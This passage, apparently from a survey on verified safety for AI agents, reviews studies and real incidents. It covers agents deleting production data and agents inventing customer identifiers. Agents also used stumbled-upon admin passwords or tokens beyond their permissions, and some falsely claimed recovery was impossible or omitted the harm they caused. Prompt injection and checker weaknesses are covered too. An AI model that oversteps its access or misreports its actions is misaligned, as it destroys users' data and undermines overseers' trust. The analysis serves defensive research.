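An agent can also finish the task and then keep going. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents in the example deleted that file.

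Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager if the request did not authorize it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location such as a folder of access keys. Each of the 500 scenarios contains traps that a program can detect. A scenario enters the benchmark only if an agent could finish the task without triggering a trap, and if a scripted reckless agent triggers more traps than a scripted cautious one. They ran four agent products with six models, for about 7,500 runs. The table shows the share of runs that triggered a trap, for the three models they ran in all four products.

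| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The surrounding program made more difference than the model. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, still completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. The rates of flagged runs are probably somewhat too high. When a person re-examined 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

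Telling the agent what the user had consented to reduced overeager behaviour, but not reliably. Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph stating this consent from 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code. The rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On scenarios that also varied in wording, files and distractions, the difference with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it searched for scenarios that provoke such behaviour.

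A rule that confines the agent to the folder would permit deleting `.env.old`, because the file is in the folder. The flow theorems would permit it too, since the request came from the user and the deletion sends nothing to anyone. If somebody had labelled the password file confidential, the theorems could at least stop an agent from sending its contents to an outsider. A rule that allows the agent to delete only files the user has named would prevent the loss, but the user would then have to go through the folder and do most of the tidying.

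Agents also complete fewer tasks under broader restrictions. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under a strict access policy derived from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. Their success rates on a set of command-line tasks fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points.

### The verifier tax

The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline and a shop. The agent must follow a written company policy that requires it, for example, to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. The simulated software does not enforce all of these rules, so an agent can break the policy and still complete the task.

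Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, separated the two outcomes. For task $i$ of $n$, let $R_i = 1$ if the final database is correct and $V_i = 1$ if the agent broke the policy at least once, with 0 otherwise. The safe success rate is

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i).$$

The tests used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with and without a checker that reviews each proposed action before it runs. The checker is the same language model with a different prompt. If it rejects an action, the agent can revise it. After three rejections in a row, the program lets the last proposal through, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs with a checker. The table compares the plain agent with a version that plans its steps and has a checker whose prompt includes the policy.

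| Model and setting | Success, plain agent | Safe success, plain agent | Success, with checker | Safe success, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the checker blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. Yet the rate of safe success stayed below 5% in all but one of the conditions tested, because agents seldom found a permitted way to finish after a rejection. Planning and checking also multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

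Safe success was already close to zero without checking, so the table does not show that checking reduces it. The larger problem was that the models invented identifiers. In one retail task, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent got into an account. Sah and colleagues found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. This rate is hard to reconcile with a checker that blocks 94.1% of violations, unless the audit also counted blocked attempts or the checker missed most of the invented identifiers.

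A later survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), rated the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", the lowest of its four grades. This grade means that further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. The finding rests on one study in a narrow simulated setting, and nobody has replicated its figures.

The result is also weak evidence about proved monitors, since no proof covered this checker. The integrity labels in FIDES would not have caught John Doe either. The model made up the name in a conversation with a trusted user, so FIDES would have labelled it trusted. Sah and colleagues propose requiring every identifier in a tool call to have appeared in an earlier tool result, which fits the problem better. A monitor could enforce this rule exactly and would have blocked the call with the invented name. But the agent would still have had to persuade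 the real customer to identify himself, and these models were bad at recovering from a refusal.

### Rules that depend on the conversation

Larger models do better on such tasks, and tests with them show more clearly how much a strict rule reduces performance. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared a fixed-code guard, which reads only the arguments of a tool call, with a language-model checker that reads the whole conversation. The paper used 50 airline tasks from a newer version of the benchmark and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

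| Model | No guard | Fixed code | Checker that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With the fixed guard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every request that the policy forbids, in every attempt. But its success on tasks that required changing a booking fell from 50.0% to 19.2%. About two thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the customer saw a summary and agreed to it, and a call's arguments don't contain that information. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of their own checker, GPT 5.4 failed every task that required a change.

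People can prove theorems about programs like the fixed guard, but not about programs like the better checker. Moving part of the conversation into typed data can narrow this gap. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a tool that the agent uses to ask the customer for permission and that returns the answer as a structured record. A monitor can then require such a record before each cancellation. There were many violations to catch, with two small models breaking the company's policy at least once in 123 of 164 runs and 151 of 163 runs, respectively. The record proves consent only to what the customer was shown, so the request has to state the booking and the price correctly.

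### What decides the damage in a database

Some mistakes will get past any practical rule, and then the damage depends on what the system can undo. Agents deleted production data in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents. After these incidents, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested how much the outcome depends on the model, the guard in front of the database and the database engine (the software that stores the data, such as MySQL).

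In one part of the study, scripts with no AI model applied 22 typical mistakes to four engines under different permissions and backup arrangements. In the other part, six small open-weight models worked on nine engines, for 9,468 trials in all. The models received routine-sounding requests, such as to reduce disk usage at once because the disk was 95% full. Kaya and colleagues marked every 50th record as protected and counted a loss as permanent if the engine's own recovery features could not reverse it.

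With default settings, the share of trials with a permanent loss ranged from 0% on Cassandra to 15.5% on SQLite. Across the four main models, it ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%. The spread between engines was 1.13 times the spread between models, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.39, so neither the engine nor the model clearly mattered more. These rates overstate the loss of original data, because only a backup copy was lost in 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss. This usually happened because the user had asked the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup.

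Agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra. Its result was still zero because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the snapshots restored everything. Kaya and colleagues added this recovery test after seeing their first results and ran it seconds after each mistake, sooner than most people would notice it. In the scripted part, the vendors' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected records on all four engines.

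The effect of the restricted account depended on which operations it blocked. On Valkey, where the account could not empty a whole database, it cut the loss of original records from 11.1% of trials to zero. On PostgreSQL the rate stayed at 4.9% because the account could still delete rows, and some agents that were refused permission to empty a table deleted its rows instead. A denylist, which blocks commands that match dangerous patterns, stopped some mistakes that the restricted account allowed, but the same people wrote both the list and the mistakes in the same week. Neither guard stopped a script that mistakenly ran a clean-up of test data on the live data, because every deletion in it was an ordinary one.

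Even with a theorem that the agent can never drop a table, those rows could still have been lost in the PostgreSQL trials. A flow theorem would have prevented some of the losses. One task included a support note with a hidden order to delete cancelled purchases, and on PostgreSQL that order caused 11 of the 21 losses of original records under default settings. No attacker caused the other losses. An operator could prevent those by forbidding row deletion, but then the agent could not do the clean-up tasks. The restricted accounts limited useful work much less, where the study could measure this. Success on simple tasks fell by at most 9 percentage points, though the accounts also block changes to a table's structure that a user might legitimately want.

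In 24 of 4,032 restricted trials, agents escaped the restriction by finding and using an administrator's password that the testers had left in a table. In most of these trials, the agent did so to make a change the user had requested. The restricted account's limits still held, but the agent was no longer using that account, so a proof that relied on those limits would have rested on a false assumption.

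### From test rates to rates in use

All these tests expose the agent to a hazard. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how much the hazard matters by rebuilding reported incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacked only the hazard. In one pair, running the project's tests wipes the live database in the hazardous version and a temporary database in the other. Across 48 rebuilt cases without an attacker, five models caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

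If each task contains at most one hazard $h$, and harm requires a hazard, the rate in use is

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \sum_h \Pr(h)\,\Pr(\text{harm} \mid h).$$

The tests estimate only the second factor. Suppose an agent causes harm in 25% of the tasks that contain a hazard. It would cause harm once in 2,000 tasks if one task in 500 contained a hazard, but once in 80 if one in 20 did. None of these studies measured how often hazards occur in ordinary work, and their designers chose scenarios that would separate careful agents from careless ones. The second factor is also uncertain, because the database study tested only small models and the verifier-tax study tested only two models.

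The defences in the rebuilt incidents also had drawbacks that a harm rate does not measure. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, and approved only what the task had asked for, none of the five models caused harm. But one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. Another defence followed each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. It cut harm by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 run in 40 on cases where the model had usually failed, but whoever writes such a warning must already know about the hazard.

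## Studies of errors in the policies themselves

A monitor could enforce some of the rules that agents broke in those tests, such as the rule to read the eligibility record before paying a refund. But it enforces whatever formula it is given, and a proof about the monitor relies on the same formula. If the formula is wrong, the monitor holds the agent to the wrong rule on every run. Several studies from 2026 measure how often such errors occur, both when language models translate written rules into formal ones and when people set permissions themselves.

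### One sentence, two rules

Suppose Paul adds a sentence to the firm's policy: "The assistant may pay a new supplier once Ines has approved it." The monitor records each approval as $\mathrm{Approve}(x,m)$, where $x$ is the supplier's account and $m$ is the amount Ines saw when she clicked. A subscript gives the step at which an event happens. For new suppliers, a developer could write the rule as

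$$\mathrm{Pay}_t(x,n) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' < t,\ \exists\, m:\ \mathrm{Approve}_{t'}(x,m)$$

or as

$$\mathrm{Pay}_t(x,n) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' < t:\ \mathrm{Approve}_{t'}(x,n).$$

"It" means the supplier in the first formula and the payment in the second. Both formulas block a payment to a supplier Ines has never approved and allow a €90 payment after she approves €90, so a tester who tries only those two cases will see no difference.

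If Ines approves €90 to a new bindery for a sample, and the bindery sends an invoice for €480 a week later, the first rule lets the assistant pay the invoice and the second doesn't. Dongol's *Tool Approval* and *Call Approval* differ in much the same way. A policy prover could find this case, because the first rule allows every payment the second does, and others too. The prover could not determine which rule Paul meant, and he may not have noticed that his sentence had two meanings.

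### What language models get wrong

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave Claude 372 written access rules and asked it to write each one in Rego, a widely used policy language. With a single direct prompt, the model returned code for only 77 of them, and 57 of those passed every automatic check.

Some of the rules that the model did write were wrong in ways that a compiler can't detect, which makes them harder to notice than missing rules. It got five of the eight rules that forbid something wrong (62.5%). It dropped the ownership condition from three of five rules about people's own records, and the status condition from four of nine rules about things like "pending" orders. These samples are very small, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the error rate on prohibitions is wide, from about 24% to 91%.

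The typical faulty prohibition set access to "no" by default but contained no active ban. On its own, such code refuses every request, but if another rule grants the access, no ban overrides that rule.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also describe how "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse. The model writes the test `input.subject.role == "nurse"`. For a person $s$ who asks for patient $p$'s chart, the intended condition and the generated one are

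$$\mathrm{Nurse}(s) \wedge \mathrm{AssignedTo}(s,p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Nurse}(s).$$

The correct rule needs a record of which nurse is assigned to which patient. The generated rule checks only the nurse's role, which is easier to test because it doesn't depend on the patient. It gives the right answer for the assigned nurse and for a receptionist, so the error appears only when someone tries a nurse from another ward. The paper does not report how often this error occurred.

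The paper's own system first breaks each rule into six parts, including the subject, the action and any condition, and then generates and tests the code. It produced passing code for 50.3% of the 372 rules, compared with 15.3% for the direct prompt. It got seven of the eight prohibitions right and kept every ownership and status condition. The perfect scores on those conditions are weak evidence, because the system already checks for almost the same thing the score measures. It searches for phrases such as "their own" and sends the code back if the matching condition is missing. The system also generates its tests from the same six parts as the code, so if it misreads a rule, the tests can contain the same mistake.

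Planning requirements seem no easier. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. They concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Such translations usually have valid syntax, so a planner will accept many of the wrong ones. The percentages may differ for other tasks or newer models. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

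### Planting errors to test the tests

If translations are this unreliable, somebody has to check them and test the checks too. One way to test the checks is mutation testing, in which a tester plants errors in a correct policy and counts how many the checks catch.

In *Text2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn requirements documents into policy graphs, whose edges connect groups of users to the resources they may or may not use. They then ran five structural checks on each graph to find problems such as sentences that produced no rule and pairs of rules in which one allows what the other forbids.

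The checks caught 915 of 918 errors of eight kinds, but Habib and colleagues had designed those errors to exercise the checks. They therefore planted four more kinds, based on mistakes their system had made. The checks caught at least 96% of the errors in each of three kinds, but only 11 of 120 (9.2%) in the fourth, in which a permission names a broader resource than the sentence it came from. In one example, a permission for a patient's medical ID number becomes one for the whole patient record, which also contains the patient's password and security question. The new rule connects a valid group to a valid resource and conflicts with no other rule, so the graph is still well formed.

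*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a second system by the same group, which compares meanings using a method called back-translation. A program writes each formal rule as a plain English sentence, and a language model judges whether the original text states that rule. The table compares the methods.

| Check | Errors | Caught |
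|---|---|---|
| Structural checks | eight kinds designed for these checks | 915 of 918 |
| Structural checks | broader resource | 11 of 120 |
| Search for a narrower resource named in the sentence | broader resource | 114 of 120 |
| Back-translation | broader resource | 109 of 120 |
| Back-translation | six kinds of wrong meaning | 615 of 650 |
| Back-translation and five fixed checks | real errors in 714 sentences | 26 of 31 |

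Back-translation wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct permissions. On real output, the full check sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a person, which is a manageable number to read. Three of the five errors it missed were rules that had lost a condition but otherwise stayed close to the original wording. The check could miss an error in Paul's sentence for the same reason, because the back-translations "may pay a supplier Ines has approved" and "may pay an amount Ines has approved" both sound like what he wrote.

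Planted errors also reveal gaps in the checks. The first version of the Text2NGAC checker missed every invented permission in two of the four document sets. After Habib and colleagues required each edge to list the sentences it came from, the checker caught them all. But a good score on errors that the designers chose is weak evidence. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) reports on a test suite that had passed its own certification. When an outside reader specified ten new faults, the suite caught five. No test triggered three of the five it missed, and the other two corrupted internal data that no test examined.

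### Templates that leave less to the model

The second system also limits what the model can write. For each sentence, the model fills in a template that states who may do what, to which resource and under what condition. A grammar forces the output to fit the template, and a program with fixed rules builds the graph from it. The grammar corrected the form of the rules but did little to correct their meaning. It raised the share of outputs that compiled from 95.5% to 100% (all 714), while the share that exactly matched the reference answers rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

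Exact matching is a harsh test because there are often several correct ways to write a rule, so Habib and colleagues also checked each output against its sentence, without knowing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7% of the template system's outputs faithful, compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for the others. An output could count as faithful despite minor problems, such as a name that is too general. In an access rule, such a name can cover a whole record instead of just an ID number. Only 77.0% of the outputs had no problem at all.

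Conditions in the template can also be lost before the rule is enforced. These policies were enforced by a NIST reference implementation that can't check conditions, so the standard export turned them into comments. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) were broader than the text allowed. The software still gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because Habib and colleagues had derived those answers from the graph without its conditions. They recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions and has the application check them.

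### Rules that are always true

A rule can also fail because it has nothing to check. Moon and Varshney found this problem when they generated specifications for agents built on PocketFlow. Their pipeline starts from a template with fields that record what the agent does, such as which files it has read, and the safety rules refer to those fields. One of their two test agents retrieves documents to answer questions, and the template had no field for that agent's sensitive operations.

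The model that writes the safety rule normally has no access to the agent's code, so that it can't just restate what the code already does. Without access, the model used an existing field as a stand-in, and the rule still had something to check. In a comparison run, Moon and Varshney gave the model access to the code. It detected that the template didn't fit and left the field unwritten, so the rule about that field was true in every state the agent could reach.

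The rule on Paul's payment log could fail in the same way. It requires

$$\forall (x,n) \in \mathrm{log}:\quad x \in K \;\wedge\; n \le 500.$$

If the program makes payments but never writes them to the log, the log stays empty. Any statement about every entry in an empty log is true, so the rule holds even if the assistant sends €40,000 to a stranger. The proof by induction also becomes easier, because no step changes the log.

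Moon and Varshney had three checks meant to catch bad specifications, and the empty rule passed them all:

- **Resolution.** The specification must parse and have consistent types.
- **Vacuity.** The proof must fail when the pipeline removes nearly all of its content.
- **Discrimination.** The proof must fail when a language model plants a plausible mistake in it.

The last two checks alter only the proof file and test the part of the proof that connects the detailed model to the abstract one. The empty rule was in another part, and Dafny also accepted it, correctly, because it was true. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. For Paul's rule, the verifier would have to show that some run leads to a log with an entry.

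Hickey (2026) proposes two related checks in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* but has no results for them yet. The first requires a proof that at least one input satisfies the specification's preconditions and gives an acceptable result. This would catch contradictory assumptions, like the impossible equation in Tolmach and Klaus's Lean example, but not the empty log, where every result is acceptable. The second inserts bugs into the program itself and checks that the proof fails each time. This should catch the empty log, because the proof would still succeed after a bug removed the payment limit.

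### Requirements nobody wrote down

All of these methods compare a formal rule with something that already exists, such as a sentence, a program or another rule, so they can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. If Paul never thought to require a phone call when a supplier changes its bank details, a model has no sentence to mistranslate or condition to drop. The rest of the policy can still compile, pass every test that uses planted errors and translate back into exactly what he wrote.

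Even the stricter of the two approval rules has such a gap. After Ines approves a €90 payment to the bindery, the assistant can make that payment any number of times, because neither Paul nor the developer wrote that an approval covers only one payment. A tester who thinks of trying a second payment will find the gap, but no check can derive that test from the text.

The text can also contain a requirement that nobody at the firm intended. Habib and colleagues planted 24 malicious sentences in a requirements document, and their first system turned 16 of them into rules granting the permission the attacker wanted. The system's structural checks could not catch these rules, because each one did come from a sentence in the document. Back-translation would have the same problem.

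### People who set permissions

People also write policies that are too broad. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the cloud permissions of 789 real applications with what their code needed and found that 47.7% had too many. The main cause was wildcards, which grant a whole family of permissions at once. According to Security Boulevard's *Mismanaged IAM Can Lead to Data Breaches* (2022), the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that 99% of the cloud users, roles and services it examined had permissions they did not use. An unused permission isn't always a mistake, though, because a firm may need one only to restore a backup. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18% of organizations, Amazon's AI services could take on roles with seriously excessive permissions.

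Users of coding agents do much the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent, although the second looks much narrower, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere.

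*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected by rules they write themselves, in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. Another group, of 35 people, first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

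The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the other group. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Some may have wanted the insurance. Yan recruited extra participants only for the rule-writing group, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

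Proving that an agent follows an "ask" rule gives only a weak guarantee. The proof can establish that a prompt came before the action and that somebody clicked "yes", but the protection depends on how carefully that person read the prompt.

### People who approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't show that they approve requests without reading them, since most are probably harmless.

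A test with 1,053 paid professionals gives better evidence. While they worked on a coding task, the testing company replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The participants had nothing to lose in the test environment and might take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change that replaces most permission requests with an automated reviewer. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, but it is a language model, so its decisions come with no guarantee.

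Reading a request carefully doesn't help if it leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed only the command `python3 setup.py` and not what the script would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs. For example, Ines can't tell from "pay €430 to the printer" that the assistant paid the same invoice yesterday.

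A refusal may also leave the agent's limits unclear. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one practitioner refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Users often want an agent to try another way, but this can feel like overreach if they objected to the purpose of the action and not just to one permission.

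People seem to review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans may need correcting more often, but a plan also shows what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often does not.

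## What the record of real incidents shows

Public incident reports show which mistakes have led people to lose data or money. Experiments can't show this, though they can measure how often people approve a dangerous command. We can also use the reports as a practical test of the guarantees by working out, for each loss, which theorem would have applied and what somebody would have had to write down beforehand.

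### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*, all made public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. Each candidate needed a working link and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. Another 52 leads did not meet this requirement and are excluded from every count. One curator assigned the labels and a second person checked them all, but the second person could see the first's choices, so nobody knows how often two independent coders would agree.

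The registry separates realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, such as an exploit that worked on a live product but hurt nobody. It also records how each event became known and whether the agent acted, was the target, or gave advice that a person followed. The table covers the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realized harm |
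|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 72% of these records but only 3 of the 81 realized harms. Thirty-four of the 81 (42%) were safety failures with no attacker.

In a second catalogue, which Wang, Alam and colleagues compiled for their replications, 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm (86%) had no attacker. Only 2 of the 72 were prompt injections, compared with 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products. Much of the gap between this 86% and the first catalogue's 42% probably comes from the rules for what to include. The second catalogue includes only harm that followed from an action the agent chose, leaves out agents with malicious owners,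 and puts attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group.

### Why the counts are not rates

Suppose agents complete $N$ runs, a run causes a certain kind of harm with probability $h$, and such a harm reaches the catalogue with probability $r$. The expected number of records is

$$C = N h r.$$

A catalogue supplies only $C$. Comparing harms without an attacker (0) and with one (1) removes $N$ but not the reporting:

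$$\frac{C_0}{C_1} = \frac{h_0}{h_1} \cdot \frac{r_0}{r_1}.$$

In the second catalogue, the ratio of harms without an attacker to harms with one is 62 to 10. If harms without an attacker were about six times as likely to become public, agents would cause the two kinds equally often. A difference of that size is plausible, because the owner of a deleted database notices within minutes, while an agent that sends a file to a stranger may leave nothing for the victim to notice. Finding only two prompt injections is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

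Kumar and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records. Excluding it raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. An attack campaign counts as one record, however many victims it has. News reports seldom cover safeguards that work, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources don't establish how any safeguard performed. The researchers searched in English and disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

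Many incidents are also missing from the record. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), compared samples of incidents with "agent" in the title from two older repositories. One sample had 20 incidents, the other had 16, and only six were in both. If the repositories had collected incidents independently, this overlap would imply a total of about $20 \times 16 / 6 \approx 53$ such incidents, of which the two samples held 30. The repositories rely on much of the same press coverage, so the true number is probably higher.

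Some reports are wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of 253 incident records, usually to fix a number, date or model name, and found two that were contradicted by their own sources. One of the two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

### Replit and the code freeze

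In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the production database. It then told him a rollback would not work, according to Fortune (2025), but he recovered the data. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that previews, testing and production all used the same database. The application was a demo, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

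No untrusted text was involved, so a theorem about untrusted data would not have helped. A monitor could have enforced the freeze if it had been stored as a value in the monitor's state, but it was stated only in the conversation.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a different remedy, which was to separate development databases from production ones automatically. This rule is better because it also protects the data when there is no freeze, and nobody has to work out in advance which commands will write to a database.

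Neither rule covers the false statement about recovery, which was an answer, not an action. A user who believed it might never have tried the rollback. Such statements are common in the replications by Wang, Alam and colleagues, where the closing message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Alexey Grigorev published as alexeyondata, describes the loss of DataTalks.Club, the course platform he runs. He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages in a state file. On 26 February 2026, he had Claude Code use the same setup for a new website. The agent had advised keeping the two separate, but he shared the setup to save 5 to 10 dollars a month.

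The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and began building everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev let the command run, and it deleted the database, its automated snapshots and the rest of the platform. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

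A short rule expresses what he wanted, which was that the agent delete only what it had created during the task:

$$\mathrm{Delete}_t(r) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' < t:\ \mathrm{Create}_{t'}(r).$$

This is a safety property, and it would have protected the production database, which was years old. But the monitor would have to check each deletion at Amazon's interface, because the text `terraform destroy` is the same whichever state file is in place. A rule based on the command's text could not allow deletion of the duplicates while blocking deletion of the platform.

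A rule requiring approval would probably not have prevented the loss. Grigorev saw the proposal and found it logical because Terraform had created the duplicates. A theorem that every destructive command has the user's consent could have held even as the platform was destroyed. Grigorev would have had a better chance of catching the mistake if the request had listed the resources by name.

### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

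In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the personal agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue told it several times from her phone to stop, without effect, and had to run to the computer. Wang, Alam and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails.

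Control-flow integrity is relevant here even though nobody attacked the agent. The two inboxes are a rough two-run test of it. The request was much the same for both, but the emails, which are untrusted data, were different, and the agent took different actions. An agent built like CaMeL would have written its plan before opening the inbox, and a plan for suggesting deletions doesn't need a delete call.

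That argument depends on compaction being the cause. Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive. She wondered whether she had missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Settings files count as trusted, so a leftover instruction could have put deletions into the plan from the start. A monitor that required a recorded approval for each email would have worked in both cases, because it keeps approvals in its own state, where compaction can't remove them.

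However, the approval rule works only if the agent deletes through a typed delete call. The screenshot Yue posted shows the agent running shell commands instead, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep.

### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes software for running car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to a summary on bubbles.town, it found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes, with no confirmation step.

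Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Railway later recovered the data from backups of its own and changed its interface to delay deletions, according to Kaya and colleagues.

A policy prover could have caught the fault in the token. If the outer limit allowed only changes to domains, the containment query would have returned the deletion of a production volume. But someone would have had to think to check that token. A prover that examined only the permissions the firm meant to give the agent would have found nothing wrong, because the agent used permissions outside that set. Agents also went outside their intended permissions in the trials by Kaya and colleagues where they used an administrator's password they had come across.

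Confidentiality labels would not have helped either. The token was secret, but Railway was entitled to receive it, so sending it there would not have broken a rule about who may read it. Even with a properly limited token, the agent might have deleted a staging volume, because its own access could well have allowed that.

### The Copilot email that sent data out

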